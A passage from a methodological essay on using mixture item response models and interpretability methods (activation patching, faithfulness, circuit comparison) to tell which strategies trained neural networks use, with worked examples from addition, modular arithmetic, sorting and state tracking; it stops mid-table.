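
The calculation also treats ability as known, but a mixture Rasch model has to estimate it. If strategy A succeeds 90% of the time on every item and strategy B 70%, a single class with two levels of ability (2.20 and 0.85 if all the difficulties are zero) explains the answers as well as two classes would. The gap between the strategies therefore has to vary from item to item, and ideally B should do better on some items.

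Benchmarks, the standard public tests for AI models, are poor tests of strategy once most models score near the top, and some routine ways of filtering their items make this worse. Li and colleagues drop items that models solve more than 95% of the time on average, and items on which success hardly correlates with the total score. Both rules are sensible for measuring ability, but if 4% of the networks use a different strategy and only they fail an item, the 95% rule deletes the item that would have identified them. The correlation rule tends to delete items on which a generally weaker strategy does better.

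Networks that score almost the same on a standard test can differ widely on other items. The 100 fine-tuned BERTs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test for their task. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", in which the two sentences use the same words but neither follows from the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

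Harder variants of an item can help when every network solves the original, as in one task described later, where all the networks are perfect at the input length they trained on. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no items, repeated sampling on the existing items cannot detect the improvement. Adding three new items to each benchmark shrank the combined size of its three largest gaps in difficulty by 21% to 39%. But a harder item may still fail to distinguish the strategies. A twelve-digit sum without carries may be harder than 357 + 245, yet all three strategies give the same answer to it.

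### What right-or-wrong scores leave out

One-step carry and no carry both get 357 + 245 wrong, so scoring the item as right or wrong does not separate them. But one-step carry gives 502 and no carry gives 592. Recording the actual answer can therefore make an item nearly decisive between two strategies when right-or-wrong scoring would provide no evidence.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice benchmark items. Taking account of which wrong option a model preferred doubled the information an item gave about the model's ability. This means that weak and strong models prefer different wrong options. A mixture model of wrong answers has to allow for that, or it may classify two levels of ability as two strategies.

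The probability a network gives to the right answer is also more informative than a right-or-wrong score, since a network that gives it 0.55 and one that gives it 0.95 may both count as correct. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 test takers with recorded probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with scores alone. The simulations assumed that probabilities are less noisy than single answers. Probabilities are unavailable for some commercial models, and for a model that reasons at length before answering, the probability of the final answer is not directly available.

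Answer formats can create patterns in test scores. One of Ali's 24 models, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it did well on questions whose correct option was A. After general skill, the strongest pattern in the full set of right-or-wrong scores followed the letter of the correct option. When Ali removed this model, that pattern was no longer unusually strong. Asking each four-option question four times, with the correct answer at a different letter each time, largely solves the problem. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right.

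Items can also be near-copies. If a test contains ten rewordings of one question, networks tend to get them right or wrong together for reasons unrelated to strategy. *Beyond the number of classes* discusses how this dependence leads to classes of no substantive interest. The count of 40 items above assumes that the items are independent once the strategy is known.

None of this analysis is possible with average scores alone. Li and colleagues show two models that, like Anna and Ben, had the same score (0.833 on a commonsense test), although one did better on the harder items and the other on the easier ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators routinely discard the answers to individual items once they have computed the averages. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Each dataset covers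 only 11 to 252 of those models, which is few for fitting a mixture model, particularly after removing related models.

### Writing down the predictions first

Before fitting anything, the researcher should write down the answer that each candidate strategy predicts for every item, as in the addition table. After seeing the answers, it is too easy to find a procedure that fits whatever classes the model produced. For example, a researcher who expected only full carry and no carry might call a class that misses 357 + 245 "careless". That label would be much harder to justify if the researcher had written down in advance that one strategy predicts 502.

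As with response times in people, the items used to form the classes cannot also be used to test them. Even if all the networks used the same procedure and differed only by chance, a two-class model could split them into groups that seemed to differ on those items, but the difference should disappear on new ones.

Fei and colleagues tested their statistical model by hiding a random fifth of all combinations of AI model and item and predicting them from the rest. This checks the statistical fit well, but their model was fitted to other AI models' answers to each hidden item. To test a strategy, a researcher should hold back a whole type of item, such as four-digit sums. If three-digit sums produced a class that seems to use one-step carry, its members should answer 5,502 to 4,357 + 1,245, where the right answer is 5,602. Careless users of the school method would make varied errors.

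A researcher who also holds back some of the networks must keep related networks on the same side of the split, or near-copies of the held-back networks will have helped to form the classes. In one test of their ability estimates, Li and colleagues set aside all 321 Mixtral models and estimated the item difficulties from the other 3,296. Their average error in reconstructing a model's accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with a little over 3 when they split the models at random.

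## Finding out which mechanism a network uses

A researcher's predictions for the test items cover only the network's answers. To find out how the network reaches those answers, the researcher also needs to predict its internal activity. The researcher should write these predictions down before looking inside, because a network contains so much activity that some of it will fit almost any explanation.

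### From a candidate strategy to a signature

The researcher first lists candidate strategies and derives a signature for each, which is the pattern of probing, patching or ablation results that the strategy predicts in advance. Researchers have done this for the task of tracking a changing state, described later. Probes help locate the relevant quantities, and interventions test whether the network uses them. The researcher assigns the network to a strategy only if the results converge on it and contradict the other candidates. A network stays unassigned if it matches no signature or matches parts of two.

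For example, the made-up strategies for adding three-digit numbers (full carry, one-step carry and no carry) all give 592 for 351 + 241, because no column reaches ten. Suppose the researcher has found a component that seems to pass on the carry from the ones column. While the network computes 351 + 241, the researcher replaces that component's output with the one it gave for 357 + 245, where the ones digits produce a carry. The tens column now comes to 9 + 1. A network that uses full carry writes 0 there, passes the carry on and answers 602. A network that uses one-step carry also writes 0 but doesn't pass the carry on, so it answers 502. A network that ignores carries has no such component, so its answer should stay at 592 whichever component's output the researcher replaces.

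| Intervention | Full carry | One-step carry | No carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a ones carry into 351 + 241 | 592 becomes 602 | 592 becomes 502 | stays 592 |
| Remove the ones carry from 357 + 245 | 602 becomes 592 | 502 becomes 592 | stays 592 |

The patch in the top row distinguishes three strategies using a sum for which they all give the same answer. The bottom row helps readers avoid misinterpreting the top one. If inserting a carry changes the answer but removing one does not, the component can influence the answer, but the network normally relies on something else.

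A probe could not replace these interventions, because it shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. Even a network that never carries has to bring the two ones digits together somewhere to add them. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the network's activity by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the activity represents the digits distinctly enough, such a probe can detect a carry by weighting each ones digit by its value and checking whether the total exceeds 9.5. It can detect a carry caused by another carry just as easily, by giving the tens digits ten times the weight of the ones digits and using a threshold of 99.5.

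The probe would detect carries almost perfectly even in a network that ignores them, because the probe itself would be doing the addition. Training the same probe on the bare digits would reveal this, since it would do just as well there. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the network ignores carries, because the network may store them in a form that this kind of probe cannot detect.

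### Measuring the effect of an intervention

A patch may push a network towards another answer without changing the answer it gives. Researchers therefore often measure the logits, the scores that a network computes for every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish a clean run, on the original input, from a corrupted run, on an input that lacks the signal of interest. The patched run repeats one of these with a single component's activity taken from the other. The normalised logit difference places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

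R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. For a constructed example, take 27 + 35 = 62 as the clean input and 21 + 31 = 52 as the corrupted one, and subtract the logit of 5 as the tens digit from the logit of 6. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with the carry component's activity from the clean run, and the difference rises to 2.6. R is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8, so this one component restores 80% of the effect of the carry. An R of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing.

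Inserting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If it is, R will be close to 0.

Faithfulness is a similar ratio for a whole circuit. It measures how much of the full network's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces on its own:

F = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated).

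Here "full" is the average logit difference of the intact network over many inputs, "circuit" is the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "ablated" is the average with everything ablated. If these are 4.2, 3.8 and 0.2, then F = (3.8 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9.

A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still fail on the items that separate two strategies. Full carry and one-step carry give different answers on about 9% of three-digit sums. Suppose a proposed circuit for a full-carry network omits the part that passes a carry on. If the circuit's logit difference falls to the ablated level on that 9% of sums and matches the network's on the rest, its faithfulness is 0.91, even though it describes the wrong strategy. The researcher should therefore calculate faithfulness on the separating items alone.

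The figure also depends on what "outside the circuit" means. Under the strict definition, only the circuit's own connections stay intact, but many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two practices on the same circuits and found that keeping the extra connections inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The ablation method also matters, because setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another input can lead to different circuits.

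### Whether a network has only one explanation

The procedure assumes that the evidence can single out one strategy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, it could compute "A or B" and "A and B" and accept the cases where only the first is true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either.

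Méloux and colleagues searched in both of the ways researchers use in practice. In one, they first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. In the XOR network, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each circuit allowed, on average, about 536 consistent ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also started from two known algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. Their test resembles activation patching. They replaced an intermediate value with its value from another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked that the two gave the same output. They found 159 ways of assigning an algorithm's steps to neurons that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

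When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and under 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

These numbers are a smaller problem for assigning strategies than they seem. Many of the competing explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, which doesn't change the strategy. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so the tests could rule out very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions.

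The finding that both algorithms passed is harder to dismiss, because it means a perfect score for one strategy does not rule out another. Using a larger network may not be enough to solve this problem. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system with one input, 0 or 1, that two internal components, A and B, each copy. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are equally small. Ablating A alone doesn't change the output, because B still copies the input, so someone who relied on ablation might conclude that A has no function.

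Setting one component by hand settles the question. If the researcher keeps the input at 0 and sets A to 1, the full system outputs 1, but a description that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the description that contains only A in the same way, so only the description with both components remains. This problem also arises in practice, because large language models have backup components that take over after an ablation. The procedure therefore needs interventions for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs, just as the test needs separating items.

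*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) looks for the problem in language models and proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce almost the same output. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, the small difference in output doesn't change it. The proof establishes that such circuits exist but gives little indication of how often researchers will come across them.

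*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups that were sufficient to produce the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. If this holds more widely, researchers should identify a network's mechanism using items it answers confidently, although those items may not distinguish between the strategies.

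Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that an explanation might not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They recall a dispute over interventions that can activate dormant pathways, routes through the network that may misrepresent how it normally works. One reply was that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and control. That defence may be enough for an engineer, but it is not enough for a check on response classes. The check has to identify the procedure the network followed when it took the test, and a pathway that was dormant during the test was not part of that procedure.

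### When two circuits are one mechanism

If one network can yield many circuits, finding different circuits in two networks doesn't show that they use different strategies. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated how misleading such differences can be, using a copying task in which a language model is given a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C again, and has to continue with D. They searched for the circuit in five Pythia models under five conditions. Four conditions each used tokens from one frequency band, from rare to common, and the fifth used a mixture sampled according to token frequency. They ran the search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

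The circuits differed by token frequency, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But when the researchers ran each circuit on the other conditions, the connections found only with rare tokens helped with common ones too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Comparing the diagrams alone could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the models copy rare and common words by different methods. The researchers think the circuits differed because a network has redundant connections, and small differences in the input can change which ones the search method keeps.

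A test that could never find a difference would also have given the negative result on copying, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and in those six the same search and comparison found a difference in function. This makes the negative result on copying fairly convincing, though it covers only connections between whole components and could miss differences at a finer scale.

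However, circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits across a range of defensible analytic choices and reports that they did not do the same job. A researcher therefore has to swap the circuits and check the result rather than assume it.

Such an exchange works only inside one network, where the circuits share the same components. Between networks, it is unclear what "the same circuit" means, because head 3 in one network has no particular relation to head 3 in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of two networks may correspond. They may perform the same function, develop at the same point in training, lie at a similar depth, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights.

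These respects can come apart. Trott examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same time in every seed, after roughly a thousand training steps, but their positions varied considerably more. (Trott measured only where the heads attended, which does not prove what they contribute.)

Only function and interaction matter for assigning a strategy, because a strategy consists of steps and the order in which one step uses the result of another. Two networks that carry digits in different layers therefore use the same strategy. Researchers also have to decide how finely to describe the steps, and a long-running dispute about a very simple task shows how much this choice can matter.

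### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this on a clock with 59 hours. Nanda and colleagues had already found one algorithm for the task, and Zhong and colleagues reported a second. Both algorithms begin by representing every number as a point on a circle.

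The Clock algorithm adds angles. The number 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°, which makes 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores the points as horizontal and vertical coordinates, so it has to obtain the new point by trigonometry, for example

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do that because it multiplies information from a token by a weight that depends on other tokens.

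The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network must compute which line the midpoint is on, which amounts to computing which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. Doubling the midpoint's direction identifies the line, because twice 30° and twice 210° are both 60°. Networks can approximately double an angle without multiplying two inputs, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to compute in the layers that process each token separately.

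The Pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the sums differ. On a 59-hour clock, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

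Zhong and colleagues derived a formula for the logit that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For the right answer, the shared factor equals 1. The right answer's logit is then the same for all pairs under Clock, while under Pizza it shrinks as the two numbers move apart. On the twelve-hour clock it is 0.87 for 8 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7.

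They derived two measurements from the formulas. *Distance irrelevance* is the share of the variation in the right answer's logit that remains among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, and it should be low for Pizza. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the logits respond to small changes in each number's representation. The responses should be the same in Pizza, which uses only the midpoint of the two representations. In Clock, the response to a change in one number depends on the other number.

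One network with fixed, uniform attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 99%, while a network with ordinary attention had 0.85 and 33%. The results of an intervention agreed with these measurements, as the procedure requires. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the representation, the first network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain distances between the numbers, while the second network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

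The boundary between Clock and Pizza was less clear. Zhong and colleagues describe a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of Pizza but drew the boundary at 0.6, so a network at 0.5 could be classified as either. Some networks fell between the two algorithms. Many others used neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly represented the numbers as circles. A researcher who considered only Clock and Pizza would have had to leave most of the networks unassigned.

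The seed alone can also decide what kind of representation a network forms. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a very small network with uniform attention from 100 random starts in each of several settings. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 18 of the 100 networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and the rest formed grids or something less regular. The networks with circles worked like the Pizza algorithm.

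### Two algorithms or one geometry

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks implement the same algorithm. They grouped together all the neurons that work on one circle and examined the shape that the neurons' joint activity forms over all pairs of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer after attention responds approximately as

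cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. They prove that two shapes can result. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, the activity forms a flat disc, the same one that the midpoints form in the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of both numbers. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus. The single circle that the Clock algorithm requires at this stage cannot arise from such neurons.

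They then looked at the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in such a group of neurons, as they would for a disc. Like the Pizza network, the supposed Clock network had been computing something like midpoints.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a similar result in hundreds of newly trained networks. They recorded the pair of numbers that most activated each neuron and compared the distributions of these pairs between designs, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. Networks with uniform attention differed from those with ordinary attention by 0.03. Both differed by at least 0.17 from a design without attention that places the two numbers' representations side by side and forms a torus.

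This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but weaker evidence that Clock and Pizza are a single algorithm. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the older signatures to their own networks, neither signature always distinguished the two attention designs. The designs differed by only 0.21 in distance irrelevance but by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their table. They also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention contain an extra term that depends on the sum of the two numbers. They interpret this term as attention acting as a weak non-linear layer, and it could be a trace of the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs.

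Zhong and colleagues measured how the output depends on each input, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the shape of the activity between input and output. The output can depend on the inputs in somewhat different ways even when the shape is the same, so most of both sets of results can be right. But the later work does refute the claim that the ordinary-attention network simply adds angles.

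### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

A newer method compares networks without first identifying the algorithm they use. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) consider two networks' interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one interpretation also implements the other. They cannot check every possible network, so they generate variants by altering components that have no effect on the task. Each variant should be a new implementation of the same algorithm.

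The method then measures how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal activity into another's. If two networks use the same algorithm, each should be no closer to a variant of itself than to the other network. The score, called congruity, is 1 if a network is closer to its own variant in half of the comparisons, and 0 if it is closer in all of them. For example, if a researcher makes 100 comparisons from each side and a network's own variant is closer in 120 of the 200, the congruity is 1 − |120/100 − 1| = 0.8.

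Sun and Toneva tried this with six algorithms they had written themselves for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network, but 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, so the score also reflected that these were variations on one idea.

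They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share a design and training data, which could by themselves make their activity similar. The evidence would be stronger if congruity also distinguished models in the same family that use different algorithms.

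The method still requires looking inside the networks, since the researcher has to know which components are irrelevant before altering them. It is most useful when there are hundreds of networks. A researcher could work out the mechanisms of a few in detail and use congruity to decide which of the others to group with them.

### Fixing the level of description

Sun and Toneva's 600 networks fall into six groups or two, depending on whether two ways of sorting count as different strategies. Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence has no useful meaning until someone chooses a level of description. The dispute over modular addition illustrates this with networks that nobody programmed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the two designs with attention and two without it, one that adds the numbers' representations and one that sets them side by side.

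| What the researcher compares | Groups among the four designs |
|---|---|
| The overall computation, from two points on a circle to the point for their sum | One group |
| The shape of the first layer's activity | Two groups: a disc in three designs, a torus in the side-by-side design |
| How the output depends on each input | A range, with the adding and side-by-side designs near the ends and the attention designs overlapping in between |

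At the most detailed of these levels, the differences may be only of degree, with no distinct groups, as in the populations that Rijmen and De Boeck simulated.

Suppose fitting a mixture model to the answers of 200 networks gives two classes, one containing nearly all the networks with uniform attention and the other nearly all those with ordinary attention. A researcher who follows Zhong and colleagues would report that the classes match the mechanisms. Another who follows Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would conclude from the same answers and the same measurements of the networks that the mixture model has split a single mechanism in two. Someone free to choose the level after seeing the classes could report whichever result they preferred.

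The researcher therefore has to choose the level before the comparison, and that choice can depend partly on what the test records. Clock and Pizza networks can both answer every possible sum correctly, so no mixture model of right-or-wrong scores could tell the two algorithms apart. If the researcher records only those scores, it makes sense to count Clock and Pizza as one strategy from the start. If the researcher also records the probability that each network gives to the right answer, the two formulas predict different results for numbers that lie far apart on the circle, and the comparison can then test whether the response classes reflect that difference.

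## Two tasks on which trained networks split into distinct groups

No published study appears to have fitted a mixture item response model to many networks and checked the classes against the networks' circuits. The closest are two experiments, one on sorting numbers and one on tracking a series of shuffles, in which networks with the same design learned different mechanisms for the same task. Neither used an item response model, but both link differences inside the networks to differences in their answers, so we can work out what a mixture model could have recovered.

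Other studies come less close to checking response classes against mechanisms. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, accuracy fell into a high cluster and a low one. These clusters of scores would look the same whether the weaker networks used a different method or a worse version of the same one. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks inside networks, but for the structure of questionnaire scales rather than for groups of test takers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses both the networks' predictions and their attention patterns to identify four ways of predicting a sequence. However, its networks also differed in how varied their training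 data were, and that difference alone could create response classes.

### Two mechanisms for sorting

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to take 16 different whole numbers in random order and write them out from smallest to largest. After writing each number, the network has to find the next larger one in the list. One layer of attention is enough for this, but the networks had two, with one head in each.

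All the trained networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then ablated the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none, and no network fell in between. The researchers call the first kind *single-stage* and the second kind *two-stage*. Ablating the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in every network.

An ablation can also change nothing because a backup component takes over. That seems unlikely here, because in single-stage networks the second attention layer almost never attends to the number the network writes next. The layer probably never learned to do anything useful.

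In a single-stage network, the attention layer gives noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers on average, usually the right one and a few slightly larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues think the later parts of the network, which process each token separately, then pick the right number from these candidates. In a two-stage network, each attention layer narrows the choice to about 1.5 numbers.

The two layers of a two-stage network also divide the work according to the gap between the current number and the next. When the gap is very small, the first layer can often find the next number alone, and most two-stage networks still predict it correctly without the second attention layer. When the gap is larger, the network depends on the second layer. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing one layer at a time to attend to a number they chose. When the gap was large, forcing the second layer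 almost always changed the answer to the chosen number. Forcing the first layer, along the route that bypasses the second, had almost no effect once the gap reached 20.

They also propose that at intermediate gaps the first layer gives the second a rough upper limit for the next number, leaving the second fewer candidates to compare. When they moved the number that the first layer attended to, the second layer's choice moved in the same direction and usually stayed below that number. This supports the proposal, although the effect levelled off when they moved the number far away.

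### Lists that separate the sorting networks

The single-stage mechanism has trouble when the candidates for the next number are close together. In the list 12, 47, 63, 90, it is easy to pick out 63 as the number after 47. In a shuffled list of the numbers from 41 to 56, the candidates after 47 are 48, 49, 50 and so on, so the network has to distinguish neighbouring numbers. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 16 numbers could not sort shuffled runs of consecutive numbers like this, but two-stage networks could.

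Longer lists cause the same problem because they put more numbers in the same range. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. Two-stage networks trained on 16-number lists could sort lists of every length almost perfectly, while single-stage networks became less accurate as the lists grew.

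A mixture model therefore couldn't separate the groups using random lists of 16, because every network gets them right. It would need long lists or runs of consecutive numbers, and its success would also depend on how the answers were scored. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 32 instead, single-stage networks still got 89% of their predictions right on a run of 32 consecutive numbers. If their errors were independent, they would get all 31 steps right only about 3% of the time (0.89³¹). Two-stage networks made no errors, so marking the whole list as right or wrong would separate the groups almost completely. Among networks trained on lists of 64, even the single-stage ones sorted consecutive numbers perfectly, so this test would not separate the groups.

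Even with good items, a mixture Rasch model might not reveal two strategies. Two-stage networks do better on long lists and on consecutive runs. They also typically handle wider gaps when Gatmiry and colleagues leave a single gap in the list. No type of list in the study favours the single-stage networks, so a difference in ability could explain the results. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of how items can work differently for different groups, notes that the classes in a mixture may differ only in ability. A statistician might well see two clusters of ability but would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

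The connection between mechanism and answers also depends on the network's design. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer networks with two attention heads per layer instead of one. As before, some needed the second attention layer and some didn't, but this time all of them could sort long lists. A mixture model fitted to those answers could not detect the difference in mechanism, even with the test items that revealed it in the one-head networks.

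Four-layer networks present the opposite difficulty, because their answers distinguish fewer groups than ablations do. The ablations divided the networks into four groups, according to whether they needed one, two, three or all four of their attention layers. The answers separate at most two groups, since only the networks that needed just one layer failed on long lists. Gatmiry and colleagues did not work out whether the networks with three or four working layers use different algorithms or spread one algorithm over more layers.

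### Steering a network towards one mechanism

A network's weights start as small random numbers, whose standard deviation is called the initial scale. With a scale of 0.01 in both layers and numbers up to 128, 26 of 100 seeds produced two-stage networks. Gatmiry and colleagues then changed one layer's scale at a time, again with 100 seeds per condition. All the networks became two-stage when they raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, and none did when they raised the first layer's to 0.012. The researchers suggest that the layer with the larger weights develops first because it receives stronger corrections early in training. If that is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second has learned anything.

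Task difficulty relative to network size had a similar effect. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. With the range held at 256, lengthening the list of numbers that represents each token from 32 to 80 entries reduced the two-stage share from 100% to zero.

Steering would let a researcher decide how many networks of each kind take the test. This is useful because mixture models need many test takers. In simulations by Sen (2022), mixture models of right-or-wrong answers needed more than 2,000 for stable results. Without steering, 2,000 sorting networks would include about 520 two-stage ones. With steering, a researcher could have 1,000 of each kind, or make one kind rare and check whether the mixture model still detects it.

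But steered groups differ in more than their mechanism. Some networks with a strongly scaled second layer sorted long lists worse than other two-stage networks, and seemed to depend more on that layer. If all the two-stage networks in a sample were initialized this way, a response class might reflect the initial scale as much as the mechanism. Repeating the comparison among unsteered networks, where only the seed differs, would be safer.

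### Finding the minimum and giving change

Gatmiry and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the first step of sorting, finding the smallest number in a list. They trained the networks on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. The networks again differed in whether they needed the second attention layer, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

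Two-stage networks make more errors when many numbers are close to the minimum, as in 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, and such crowding is more common in longer lists. Single-stage networks make fewer errors on crowded lists but more on some lists with duplicates, such as 5, 9, 9, 9, 9.

The researchers suggest an explanation for the trouble with duplicates. Attention gives each number a score and a weight proportional to the exponential of that score. If the minimum has score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum outweighs the copies together only if

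exp(a₁) > n · exp(a₂), or a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

With ten copies, the minimum's score has to be at least 2.3 higher, and a second layer may help the network make that distinction.

This task suits a mixture model better than sorting does, because each group has items that are harder for it than for the other group.

| Items | Single-stage networks | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting: random lists of the training length | Perfect | Perfect |
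| Sorting: runs of consecutive numbers, longer lists | Worse | Nearly perfect |
| Minimum: many numbers close to the smallest | Better | Worse |
| Minimum: some lists with duplicates | Worse | Better |

A test of finding the minimum would need both of the last two types of item. With only random lists of increasing length, the single-stage networks would simply look more able. Random lists of 16 would barely distinguish the two kinds of network, because both are highly accurate on them.

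In a third task, the network received a set of coin values and an amount, and had to keep subtracting the largest coin that fit. With coins of 1, 5, 12 and 30 and an amount of 47, the correct output was the remainders 17, 5 and 0. Networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the relation was weaker than in sorting. Accuracy after the ablation was also spread much more evenly between zero and perfect, so any boundary between single-stage and two-stage networks would be arbitrary.

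A two-class mixture model might still fit the answers to the coin task better than a one-class model, as it did for the continuous populations that Rijmen and De Boeck simulated. The coin networks would therefore make a good control. If a procedure found two clear classes among them, its success with the sorting networks would be less impressive.

### Two ways of tracking a series of shuffles

In the second experiment, a network reads a series of moves that rearrange some objects and gives the objects' order after each move. For *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on series of 100 such moves, with either three or five objects. Most of the models were from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. Some had already learned to predict ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

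A constructed example with three objects, A, B and C, and four moves shows what the networks have to do:

| Move | Order afterwards | Total number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABC | Even |
| 1. Swap the first two | BAC | Odd |
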